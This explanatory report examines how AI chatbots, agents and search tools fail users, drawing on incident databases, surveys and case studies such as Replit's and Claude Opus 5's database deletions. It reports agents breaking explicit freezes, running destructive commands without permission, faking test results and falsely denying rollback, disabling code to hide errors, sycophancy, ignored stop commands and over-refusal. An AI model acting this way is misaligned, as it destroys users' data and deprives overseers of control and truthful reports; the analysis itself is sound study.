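# How AI tools fail their users: deleted data, support for harmful beliefs, and invented search answers

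## Chatbots, agents and AI search: what a user sees when they fail

In the everyday sense, an AI tool is a program that takes a request in ordinary language and answers it or carries out a task. Chatbots such as ChatGPT hold a conversation. Agents such as Claude Code work on a person's files and accounts. AI search tools retrieve web pages and write an answer from them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research that more than a hundred experts helped guide, reports that at least 700 million people a week used the leading systems by early 2026.

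Each of these tools can fail a person who uses it in good faith. An agent can destroy data that nobody asked it to touch. A chatbot can endorse a belief or a plan that harms the user or someone else, and an AI search tool can return a false statement with a citation. These failures look different on the screen, but all three tools use a language model.

### From predicting text to answering requests

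A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict what comes next. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model computes a probability for each token that might follow. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. A paragraph takes a hundred or more rounds. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model learns to predict from billions or trillions of examples.

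Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that next-token prediction supplies no labels for factual correctness or helpfulness. It trains a model to approximate the patterns in its training text. The likely continuation is often true when the text on a subject is plentiful and accurate, but when there is little text, the model can still produce a plausible continuation that may be false.

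A model that has only been pre-trained is also a poor assistant. The University of New Mexico's teaching page *How language models are trained* (2026) compares two versions of one small model on the same message, from a person who feels overwhelmed with work and wants to know what to do. The version with only pre-training continues the message as text, because nothing has marked it as one side of a conversation. The other version has also had post-training, a second stage that turns a text predictor into something that responds to requests.

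In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI describe an early method for that second stage, which they applied to the company's GPT-3 model. First, 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a separate program, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the researchers adjusted the language model so that its answers scored higher with the reward model. In tests, contractors preferred the new model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the text supplied, the rate of made-up information fell from 41% to 21%.

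That is a large improvement, but a lot of made-up information remained. The score in this recipe reflects what a particular group of people preferred to read. People usually prefer true answers, but not always. They often like to hear that they are right, so training on their ratings can also reward agreement. Developers have since added other training signals. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, replaced part of the human rating with feedback from an AI model that applies a list of written principles. In mathematics and programming, developers also reward answers that pass an automated check, but no such check exists for an opinion about somebody's business idea.

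### Tools, permissions and retrieved pages

A language model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, developers connect it to tools. Simon Willison, a software developer, defines an agent as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model outputs a request, for instance to list the files in a folder. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, executes the request and feeds the result back in as more text, and the model then outputs the next request. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes the harness as the layer through which a model receives context, uses tools and produces effects outside itself.

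Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to submit receipts from a business trip. The agent reads each photo, extracts the amount and the vendor, picks a category and files the claim in the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding a nightly cap, the agent may stop and ask whether to look up the expense policy before it tries again. Without tools, the same model could read the receipts but not file the claim.

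An agent's permissions determine what it can do without asking. In Anthropic's products, a user can allow each kind of action, require approval for it, or block it, so an agent may read a calendar freely but need approval to send an invitation. This works well for short tasks, but a long task can require dozens of approvals, and Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes stop paying attention to the requests. One of its remedies is to have the user approve the whole plan before the work starts, so that they review the overall approach instead of each step.

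In AI search, software first looks for web pages relevant to the question and gives the model text from them. The model then writes an answer, usually with links. It still composes that answer token by token, so it can depart from the pages. Retrieving pages has made answers more accurate, but not fully accurate, according to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*.

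A single product may work as a chatbot, a search tool and an agent. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat window, web access and connections to other applications, so a user can chat, search and delegate work on the same page. The harm a failure can cause depends on what the tool could do at the time, which is hard to tell from the product's name.

### Three failures as the user meets them

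The following three cases are invented, though the first and the third have close relatives in the public record.

A translator asks an agent on her laptop to tidy a crowded desktop. Two weeks earlier, tired of approving every step, she set it to change files without asking her. The agent moves invoices and screenshots into new folders, then deletes a folder named "old stuff", which nobody has opened since 2019, using a command that bypasses the recycle bin. While it works, the screen shows a progress line but doesn't list the files being deleted. Afterward, she sees a clean desktop and a message that the job is done and 30 gigabytes are free. The deleted folder held scans of her father's letters, but she doesn't notice they are missing until a month later.

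*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 documented incidents, describes a case much like hers. A user asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office tasks, to clean up a desktop and could not see which files it was removing. A folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared.

In the second case, a warehouse worker has spent his evenings on an equation that he believes governs traffic jams, share prices and heartbeats. He shows it to a chatbot and asks whether it is important enough to leave his job for. The chatbot calls the equation a striking insight that specialists have overlooked, treats his doubts as the mark of a serious thinker and offers to draft a letter to a university. He can read the whole reply, and the chatbot takes no hidden actions that he would need to know about. But he can't see that the praise is weak evidence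 of the equation's worth, because the chatbot might have responded in much the same way to a quite different one. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, praise or side with the user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant.

The third case involves a tenant whose landlord has kept her deposit. She asks an AI search tool how long he may hold it. The tool answers that a landlord must return a deposit within ten days or pay double, cites a numbered section of a housing act, and links to a page on a tenants' charity's website. The charity and the page are real, and the page discusses deposits, but the rule appears neither there nor in the act. The tenant sees only a precise claim and a link to a respectable source. To find the error, she would have to read the whole page, and possibly the act as well. She withholds her last month's rent without checking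 either.

The rule in that answer is a fabrication, meaning output that is presented as a fact, source or record but has nothing to support it. The word does not imply intent to deceive. Bengio and colleagues list two other examples, legal briefs that cited non-existent precedents and a non-existent reduced-fare policy for bereaved air passengers. The more common term, hallucination, is broader. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) applies it to any case in which a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true". If an AI search tool repeats last year's tax rate from an old page, its answer is false but not fabricated, because a user who opens the link will find the claim there.

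### When the tool acts and when it speaks

The three cases differ in what still has to happen before anyone comes to harm. The translator's tool harms her directly, and her files are gone before she reads the message. In the other two cases, the harm comes through what a person believes or does in response to the tool's answer. The warehouse worker loses something only if he believes the reply and resigns, or lets the belief take over his life in some other way. The tenant's trouble starts when she decides not to pay.

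Wang and colleagues find a similar divide in their incidents. When the user takes part in each step, harm more often depends on a person acting on the output, whereas an agent that works alone for longer can make a mistake that affects the outside world before anyone reviews it. A false statement needs to be corrected, but a deletion has to be undone, which is possible only if whatever is needed to restore the data still exists.

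The distinction depends on what a tool can do, not on how good its model is. A journalist asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that could use websites, to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. Wang and colleagues observe that a tool that could only report would have answered the same request with a list. The list might have been wrong, but the journalist could have ignored it.

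The distinction between acting and speaking is also separate from how autonomous a tool is. Wang and colleagues count a bot as highly autonomous because it posted comments on Reddit for about a week without anyone noticing, although all it did was write. Amazon's voice assistant Alexa took an action when it recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees, but they count that incident as low in autonomy. The two kinds of failure can also occur together, as when an agent deletes the wrong folder and then leaves the deletion out of its summary, so that the second failure hides the first from the user.

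Even so, the distinction is useful because it shows when a person could have stepped in. Users can intervene with an agent mostly before and during its work, by setting permissions, approving actions and watching what it does. With a chatbot or AI search, they can intervene after reading the answer and before acting on it. They may have a long time to do so, but that helps only if they have some reason to doubt the answer.

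### How bad, and how far reversible

Severity is how much harm a failure does if nothing repairs it. It differs from frequency, and the standard way of testing agents, which counts the share of tasks they complete, captures neither very well. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, object that such a count treats a harmless formatting error and the deletion of files as the same kind of miss. They borrow a formula from the engineering of aircraft and reactors:

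safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation)

A violation here is a breach of a set constraint, such as a ban on destructive operations. Low-severity violations have a weight of 0.25, medium ones 0.5 and high ones 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 10% of its tasks scores 0.975, and so does one that commits a high-severity violation in 2.5%. Most people would much rather have the first agent on their laptop, but the score alone doesn't distinguish the two. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also report frequency and severity separately, and they exclude safety from their overall reliability score because, they argue, an average would hide rare catastrophes.

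Recoverability is how fully and quickly someone can restore the state before the failure, and how much effort or money that takes. If the translator's laptop had copied its files to an external drive the night before, the deletion would have been just as severe by the definition above, but it would have caused only an hour's inconvenience. For failures of speech, the state to restore lies outside the computer, so a user may still face eviction after a chatbot corrects its answer about deposits, or still be out of a job after it apologizes.

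All of these failures can happen without an attacker. Outsiders can also make an agent misbehave by planting instructions in material it will read, such as an email containing an instruction to forward the user's last ten messages. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and both Bengio and colleagues and Rabanser and colleagues distinguish it from failures in ordinary use. The remedies also differ. A defence against planted instructions would not have saved the translator's scans, because all the instructions in her case came from her.

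Deliberate misuse is also a separate problem. When a fraudster gets a chatbot to write a convincing scam letter, the tool has done what its user wanted. If a chatbot tells a person in distress that their plan to hurt someone makes sense, that agreement is itself a failure, whoever gets hurt, so the case belongs with the warehouse worker's. Harms that reach people only through institutions also fall outside the subject. A patient whose insurer refuses a claim based on a model's output never used the model and had no screen to look at or settings to change.

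## What the public incident records contain

Real cases like the three invented ones appear in two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository (for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). Their editors write a short summary of each event from published reports, mostly journalism, and link to the coverage. Wang and colleagues copied both databases on 17 June 2026 and drew their 695 incidents from the 3,754 records.

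### How 3,754 records became 695 incidents

The databases cover everything from deepfake scams to robotaxis, so the researchers first searched for records about agents. They looked for the names of 98 agent products, an "agentic" tag, or the words "agent" or "bot" in the title. This produced 979 records, or 950 without duplicates. They then read the sources behind each record and removed 255. In 135 of these, the system was not a real, deployed agent. In 52, the system had caused no actual failure or harm. In the other 68, the harm did not come from people using or encountering the system, as in a dispute over training data.

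Their definition of an agent is much wider than the one given earlier. It covers any AI system that reasons with some autonomy and acts toward a user's goal, including ordinary chatbots, Amazon's Alexa and even a Tesla on Autopilot. This breadth is mostly helpful for a survey of everyday failures.

The researchers checked a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records the search had not picked up, and 23 qualified. If the same share holds for the rest, the search missed around 230 qualifying incidents, about a quarter of the true total. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the omissions affect the counts more than the list of failure types.

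Two of the researchers described what had broken down in 200 randomly chosen incidents and grouped the descriptions into categories, which they revised with their colleagues over more than sixteen rounds. This produced 12 "failure modes". The same two people then coded 139 incidents separately and compared their answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the modes. This is good agreement, but the two coders had written the definitions together, and an outsider might sort the cases differently.

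They also coded each incident for autonomy. In a low-autonomy incident, the user takes part in each contribution the system makes, as in a chat. In a high-autonomy incident, the system leads and the user delegates, approves or watches. The corpus has 453 low-autonomy incidents and 242 high-autonomy ones, and the coders almost always agreed on which were which (kappa 0.95).

### Twelve ways for an interaction to fail

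The modes fall into three stages: while the system is working, once something has gone wrong, and over weeks or months of use.

| Stage | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Boundary violation | The system does more, or reaches further, than the user asked | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| | Unclear provenance | Users can't tell where content came from or whether a person checked it | 224 | 184 | 40 |
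| | Unclear agent role | Users don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role it acts | 88 | 63 | 25 |
| | Insufficient control | Users can't easily pause, redirect or limit the system | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| | Limited visibility | Users can't tell what the system is doing, has done or will do next | 38 | 19 | 19 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later steps or other people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
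| | No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but there is no real chance to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| | Intervention or handoff failure | Someone tries to stop the system or take over, without success | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| | No effective repair | Those affected can't undo the action, correct the output or get redress | 42 | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | The system's behaviour moves away from its role or the user's wishes | 56 | 43 | 13 |
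| | Unhealthy dependency | Users come to rely on the system for support, judgement or skills | 54 | 49 | 5 |
| | Overextended authority | Permission for one purpose carries over into others | 44 | 16 | 28 |

An incident can have several modes, so adding two rows would count some incidents twice. The counts total 1,142, or about 1.6 per incident.

Boundary violation is the largest category, and it appears in 38% of both low-autonomy and high-autonomy incidents, probably because the category is broad. It includes Operator's egg purchase, but also a case in which the image tool Playground AI lightened an Asian student's skin and gave her blue eyes when she asked for a more professional headshot. Both tools did something the user had not requested, but the two failures have little else in common.

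### Where deletion, agreement and invention fall

The 12 modes describe what a person could know or do at the time, so none of them corresponds to deleted data, harmful agreement or invented answers, which are things the tool did.

As a result, deletions are spread across several categories. The Claude Cowork case, in which family photographs were lost, illustrates limited visibility. Replit's coding agent, which deleted a company's production database (the live one that customers use) despite an explicit freeze on changes, illustrates insufficient control. Wang and colleagues classify the loss of the company PocketOS's database, which took about nine seconds, as a lack of timely intervention. They classify the erasure of a whole drive partition by Google's Antigravity as a lack of effective repair. A fifth case is an intervention failure because an agent called OpenClaw kept deleting a woman's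 email while she sent it commands to stop. The table doesn't contain enough information to work out how many of the 695 incidents were deletions.

Most invented answers fall under the categories of unclear provenance and undetected failure. ChatGPT attributed articles to *The Guardian* that the paper had never published. The consultancy Deloitte delivered an A$440,000 report to an Australian government department with fabricated references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm spotted the errors only after the report was published. The 224 provenance cases also include output that has a real source the user can't see, as in a lawsuit claiming that GitHub Copilot reproduces other people's code without attribution.

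Sycophancy has no obvious category. The closest is unhealthy dependency, which includes the case of a Belgian man who confided in a companion chatbot for six weeks. The chatbot reinforced his anxiety about the climate and encouraged self-sacrifice, and he later died by suicide. But that category concerns how much a person relies on a system, so a single flattering reply would not qualify. Another case of excessive agreement is listed under behavioural drift. An Anthropic Claude agent ran an office vending business for three weeks, and customers persuaded it to give away goods and cut prices to zero until the business went broke.

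### An unrequested purchase, an invented policy and a public feed

Some failures, such as Operator's egg purchase, don't fit neatly into any of the three categories. Geoffrey Fowler, a journalist at The Washington Post, asked the agent where he could get a dozen eggs delivered most cheaply, a search that required his logins for grocery delivery services. The AI Incident Database's *Operator* entry describes the request as a price comparison. OpenAI had said that Operator would ask for confirmation before any purchase, but it bought the eggs without asking. The company said in a statement, which the NZ Herald carried with Fowler's article, that it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests that this was not the only time.

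OpenAI promised in *Introducing Operator* that the agent would hand control back to the user when it got stuck. This didn't protect Fowler, because Operator never got stuck. It could buy the eggs using the same logins it needed to compare prices. In this respect the case resembles an unwanted deletion, although the loss was small and Fowler received the eggs.

In 2025, a support bot for Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, invented a login policy. Some customers had written to ask why switching between devices logged them out. According to Fortune, the bot replied under the name "Sam" that this was "expected behavior" under a new policy. One email, quoted by eWeek, called one device per subscription "a core security feature". Customers cancelled their subscriptions before the company corrected the claim. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reports that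 co-founder Michael Truell apologised and blamed the logouts on a bug in the handling of login sessions.

Sam's policy is a fabrication in the sense used here, but these Cursor customers had written to the company rather than gone to an AI tool for an answer. Someone who doubts a search tool's answer about a firm's rules can ask the firm, which these customers had already done. Wang and colleagues classify the case as an unclear agent role.

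In June 2025, journalists found people's medical questions, legal troubles and confessions in the public "Discover" feed of Meta's AI app. The problem was this exposure, not the model's answers. Android Authority's *Meta AI’s public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025) explains that users had pressed a Share button, and that some of them seem to have thought it saved the chat privately. Wang and colleagues write that the app "routed" private conversations into the feed, which wrongly makes the sharing sound automatic. City AM's *Inside the privacy risks of Meta’s new AI app* reports Meta's position that chats are private by default.

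That may be accurate, but the design could still have been at fault. The Mozilla Foundation's petition page *Meta* (2025) complained that the app had no clear icons or familiar cues to show that a chat was about to go public, and too little friction to prevent a mistake. More than 10,000 people signed the petition. Meta later added a pop-up warning, according to CPO Magazine. A more accurate or less agreeable model would not have kept users' chats out of the feed.

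### The same modes at both levels of autonomy

Wang and colleagues' main finding is that all 12 modes occur at both low and high autonomy, but in different forms. In undetected failure, for example, the error at low autonomy is usually in a finished text that somebody could have checked, such as the Deloitte report. At high autonomy, the error can spread further before anyone checks. An agent from Lovable, whose product builds websites and apps, wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 apps went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed the records of 18,697 users.

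How failures can be repaired also varies. Microsoft's Copilot falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on. A correction stopped the claim for three days, but then Copilot produced it again. In another incident, an agent testing what it could do in a gym's booking system removed a member who had never used the agent from a waiting list, and could not put them back.

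The contrast is plausible, and the cases illustrate it well, but as a finding about all 12 modes it is weaker than it sounds because the counts are small. Only six low-autonomy incidents were coded as "no timely intervention". The example given is an Apple notification that announced the winner of a darts final before the match took place. Nobody had asked for that notification, so "low autonomy" is an awkward label for it. Five high-autonomy incidents were coded as dependency, and the example is a driver who had come to trust Tesla's Autopilot and died in a crash. If the coders had classified a few incidents differently, either group could have been empty.

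The researchers also built the categories in a way that made the result more likely. They merged descriptions that seemed to show the same breakdown from different positions, and two-thirds of the incidents they started with were low in autonomy. Categories this broad will tend to fit whatever incidents come next, as the researchers partly concede. They also note that the incidents span 2016 to 2026 and that the high-autonomy ones come mostly from the later years, so some of the contrast is between older and newer products.

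The paper's discussion goes further, arguing that giving a system less autonomy changes how it fails but does not stop it from failing. The data can't support that claim, because neither database records how much people use each kind of tool, which we would need to know to tell whether people suffer fewer failures with less autonomous ones.

### Which failures reach a database

The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* opens with a comparison to aviation, an industry that must report its incidents under US law. Nobody has to report that an AI tool deleted a folder of photographs, so a case enters the databases when someone publishes an account of it and an editor judges that it qualifies.

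The AI Incident Database has explicit rules for that judgement. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event, an AI system that helped to cause it, and harm or near harm beyond ordinary inconvenience. A wrong answer that nobody relied on doesn't normally count. If the tenant from the earlier example had read the housing act before withholding her rent, the search tool's error would not normally have been recorded. The guide also warns that editors collect allegations without judging whether each one is true, and that wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting are probably over-represented.

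The small overlap between the two databases is another sign that coverage is patchy. Wang and colleagues compared the incidents with "agent" in the title, 20 from AIAAIC and 16 from the AI Incident Database, and found only six in both.

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reported just over 750 incidents in that database, which had 1,505 by June 2026. The increase may be due to more failures, but it may also be due to more users, more press interest or more work by the editors, so the totals don't establish a trend. Atherton and McGregor caution against treating incident counts as safety rates without a figure for how much people were exposed to the systems.

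The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs its own AI incidents monitor, which uses different rules and carries machine-written summaries. One entry, *AI Chatbots' Sycophancy Fuels Harmful Delusions and Mental Health Risks*, classes the harm described in research from MIT and Stanford as an "AI Incident". Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, a study of a general pattern is an "issue", and only identifiable events count as incidents.

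This probably affects the three failures unequally. When a company loses its database, the date is known and the owner is often angry enough to write about it. A made-up citation becomes public when a court or a client finds it. Bad encouragement from a chatbot has no comparable moment when the failure becomes obvious, and many users never see it as a failure. The cases of harmful attachment and agreement that reach the incident databases tend to involve a death or a lawsuit, so the record probably understates how common milder cases are and makes the typical case look worse than it is.

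### What ordinary users report

Unlike incident records, surveys reach people whose problems never made the news. The most detailed is King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), for which a polling firm questioned British students and UK workers in April. Among those who used AI for work or study, 85% of students and 65% of workers had met at least one problem with its output. Factual errors were the most common, reported by 37% of students and 30% of workers. Made-up sources, quotes or statistics had affected 31% of students and 18% of workers, and 25% of students and 18% of workers had received inappropriate or unhelpful advice.

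Most of the students (55%) and workers (58%) said this had caused a minor inconvenience at most, while 9% of students and 7% of workers called the problem serious. Even those small percentages could represent many people, because these tools are so widely used.

Other surveys give broadly similar results for false output. Deloitte found in 2025 that 33% of US generative AI users had encountered inaccurate or misleading output, according to EMARKETER's *One in 3 genAI users encounter inaccuracies or misleading outputs*. In the same survey, 24% reported data privacy problems, according to Captain Compliance's *Consumers Are Losing Faith in Big Tech’s AI Rush*. There may therefore be many less publicized cases like Meta's. The polling firm YouGov asked British users how often they ran into hallucinations, and a third of daily AI users answered "very or fairly often", according to Workplace Journal's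 *Most Brits who use AI do not trust chatbots for work information* (2025).

On this evidence, ordinary users report false statements more than any other failure. This must be partly because of what people use the tools for. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults and found that about four in ten used chatbots to search for information, while one in ten used them for emotional support or advice.

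But the list of problems that King's College London offered respondents included neither deleted files nor excessive agreement, so nobody could report them. The closest thing to a figure on harmful support comes from a UK survey by King's Health Partners (2026) and two partner organisations, in which 20% of the people who had sought health advice from AI said it had not encouraged them to see a professional. Failing to encourage this is different from agreeing with a dangerous plan, and some minor complaints did not require a professional.

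The figures are probably too low even for false statements, since people can only report the errors they notice. Only 43% of students and 44% of workers in the King's College London survey said they usually or always checked what the AI gave them, and a quarter of workers said they rarely or never did. In the YouGov data, frequent users were more likely to notice mistakes, yet 11% of daily users said they had never noticed one.

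## Why coding agents delete data nobody asked them to delete

Developers have described individual deletions by coding agents in enough detail to show how they happen, and most of the accounts are similar. An agent working on an ordinary task meets an obstacle, such as an error message. It acts as if something false were true, for example that a live database is a test copy. It then takes a shortcut that destroys something, and its permissions let the command run. Finally, it reports to the user, and that report may be wrong too. Most of these steps have to go wrong before anyone loses data, so there are several places to stop a deletion.

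### How Claude Opus 5 emptied a live database

In July 2026, a developer reworking the comparison pages of a personal website gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 direct access to the site's live database. The developer let the agent read the code, run commands and fix database problems on its own. Antipov (2026) gives the fullest account in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame").

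The agent began repairing the schema, which defines the database's tables and columns. The project used Prisma, a tool that stores each schema change in a file called a migration. To work out what structure a database should have, Prisma can replay all the migrations in a scratch database, called a shadow database. Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, on the toolmaker's blog, that Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking, because it is supposed to contain nothing of value.

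The agent ran a command for comparing schemas, `prisma migrate diff`, but entered the live database's address as the shadow database's. Prisma therefore dropped all 22 tables, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). This deleted the site's users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Prisma then began to rebuild the structure from outdated migrations, so it did not recreate the tables for blog posts and access keys, even as empty tables.

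A few minutes later, the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage. It then accurately reported that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content, partly from backups.

Several simple measures would have prevented the loss. The developer could have connected the agent to a test copy, where the same mistake would have destroyed nothing of value. If the agent's account had lacked permission to delete tables, the command would have failed with an error. The agent could have checked which database the address pointed to before using it. Prisma could have blocked the wipe of a database full of users and reviews, but it only warned in its documentation against using one address for both purposes.

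Madden argues that such disasters are failures of tools and not really of agents. The post promotes a new version of Prisma that has no shadow database and no command for resetting a database. The argument helps a toolmaker sell an upgrade, but it is a good one here, since a tired person could also have pasted in the wrong address. Madden concedes that no tool can stop an agent with a database's credentials from opening its own connection and running any command.

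Similar mistakes happen with ordinary files. In September 2026, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, links that make a folder in one place appear in another. A command that follows such a link can delete files outside the folder it was supposed to clean.

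### What 547 bug reports have in common

Single cases can't show which steps usually go wrong. To find out, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, collected 16,586 "issues", or problems reported by users, from the pages of 13 coding models and tools on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Three language models voted on which issues described safety failures, which left 789. Three people read these and confirmed 547. The study covers only harm from ordinary use, not from attacks.

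Each incident could have several labels. The most common, at 40.4%, was constraint violation, in which the agent broke an explicit instruction. Destructive operations, which are irreversible commands that delete data, code or system files without authorization, came second at 24.5%. In one case, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code over an eight-hour session and added 555 lines that did not work. The user said this had compromised 23 days of development. Al Hasan and Biswas also reviewed 185 research papers on the safety of AI-written code and found none that dealt with destructive operations.

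More than 65% of the incidents arose while the agent was fixing a bug or setting up and configuring software. This fits the sequence described above. Both kinds of task tend to start from something that doesn't work, so obstacles are frequent, and both require access that would let an agent take a destructive shortcut. But the figure doesn't show that these tasks are riskier than others, because nobody knows how many bugs agents fixed without trouble. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge this as a limitation, but elsewhere they write as if they had shown that write access raises the risk.

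They also coded the factors that contributed to each incident, and many incidents had more than one.

| Contributing factor | Share of incidents | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction prioritisation failure | 44.6% | The agent pursues the main task and drops a constraint on how to do it |
| Blindness to what is security-critical | 25.8% | It handles passwords, keys or login code like any other file |
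| False beliefs about the system | 24.9% | It acts on a plausible but wrong picture of the files, settings or data |
| Misconfigured tools | 24.5% | It relies on general knowledge of a tool and doesn't check the setup at hand |
| Reward exploitation | 22.3% | It makes an error or a failed test go away without fixing the cause |
| Failure to retrieve context | 19.2% | It works from an outdated version of the project's state |
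| Over-triggered safety training | 2.7% | It treats a legitimate task as forbidden |

The false beliefs often come from old information. One agent concluded from an eight-day-old notes file that a working website had a broken login, and proposed to delete the code and rebuild it. Checking the live code would have corrected the mistake.

Reward exploitation helps to explain why the shortcut is so often destructive. An agent that was supposed to fix type errors (mismatches between kinds of data) made them disappear by commenting out, and so disabling, the code that produced them. Deleting a troublesome file or table can also make errors disappear. Training may encourage such shortcuts, because the automated checks that developers use to reward code don't always distinguish between fixing a problem and removing whatever caused it.

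The percentages in the table are less reliable than they look because users' reports rarely include a full record of what the agent did, so the coders had to infer causes from descriptions of the damage. The label "instruction prioritisation failure" mostly restates that the agent broke an instruction. Some of the evidence comes from agents' own explanations, which a model writes afterward and which may have little to do with what caused the error. Al Hasan and Biswas examined 15 incidents more closely and attributed nine to the model and six to the software around it, but they call this result preliminary.

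Issue trackers, like the incident databases, overrepresent severe failures and popular products. All 19 issues that the paper cites individually come from Claude Code's tracker. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute the concentration of incidents in a few tools to those tools' popularity. The study can't show whether Claude Code is more or less safe than its rivals.

### The Replit deletion of July 2025

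In the Replit case, the user had explicitly forbidden changes. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses, was making an app on Replit in July 2025. Replit users describe the software they want and an agent writes and runs it, a practice known as vibe coding. The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 models, according to The Stack.

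The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) recounts Lemkin's posts day by day. On 17 July, he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. The next day, he complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and reports, and had lied about a test.

Then the database turned out to be empty. Fortune reports that it had held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and that the project was under a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to the live system. In messages quoted in 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*, the agent first wrote that something must have cleared the data since Lemkin's last login. It later wrote that it had run the command `npm run db:push` without permission because it had "panicked".

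In several database tools, a "push" command changes a database to match the structure described in the code. Madden warns that such commands are meant for development and delete any data that no longer fits. This may be how one command emptied the tables, but The Stack points out that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

The agent's claim that it panicked is weak evidence about the cause. It said it had reacted to database queries that returned nothing, which would be the obstacle in this case. But a language model asked to explain a disaster tends to produce the kind of explanation a person would give. The session record can confirm which command ran, but not whether the agent felt anything. According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin also asked the agent to score the severity of what it had done, and it answered 95 out of 100.

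The agent's next false statement could have made the loss permanent. It told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, did not work for databases, and that it had destroyed every version. The rollback did work. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself, while a Fast Company article quoted in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit.

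The Stack is partly right that the affair was overblown, since nobody lost the records for good. It points out that Replit's documentation said a rollback also reversed database changes, and that the "production" system was a quickly built pet project. But Replit advertised itself as "The safest place for vibe coding" and promoted its tools to people who couldn't program. Such customers could easily believe the agent and never read the documentation. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's claim if he had known then what he later learned.

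Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, NDTV reports. Replit apps had used one database for both testing and live customer data, so the agent's experiments could reach real records, SaaStr explains. The company's most important change was to give each app a separate development database and restrict the agent to it by default. Developers then had to move changes into the live database themselves, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. With the databases separated, an agent can run a wrong command without affecting customers' data.

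Enforcing the code freeze was a harder problem to fix. On 20 July, Lemkin tried again to stop the agent from changing code, and concluded that apps like Replit offered "no way to enforce a code freeze". He said the agent broke the freeze again seconds after he posted this. Masad said the company was working on a mode in which the agent could only plan and chat.

### Why a typed prohibition can fail

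Lemkin's freeze seems to have existed only as an instruction to the agent. The model predicts its output from text that includes the user's prohibition, the task, the code, the error messages and its own earlier output. The prohibition makes a forbidden command less likely, usually much less likely. Repeating it or typing it in capitals may lower the probability further, but the model can still output the command.

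With a permission, the harness or the database server checks each command the agent requests against a rule before running it. If the account has no right to delete tables, the server rejects a deletion command, whatever the model has read or written before.

Even a rule that an agent almost always follows will eventually be broken if enough people use the agent. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in one of every thousand situations where doing so would get the task done. If the situations are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 of them is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A popular agent could encounter more than 1,000 such situations in a day.

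Some of the other text may also point the agent toward the forbidden command. Madden gives the example of database tools that stop with a warning about data loss and, in the same message, name the option that overrides it. A person can stop and think at this point, but an agent trying to make the command succeed now has a working next step. Madden blames this pattern for a case in which a request about a single field ended with 87 deleted tables. Prisma has since blocked its most destructive commands when it detects that an agent is running them, until a person consents.

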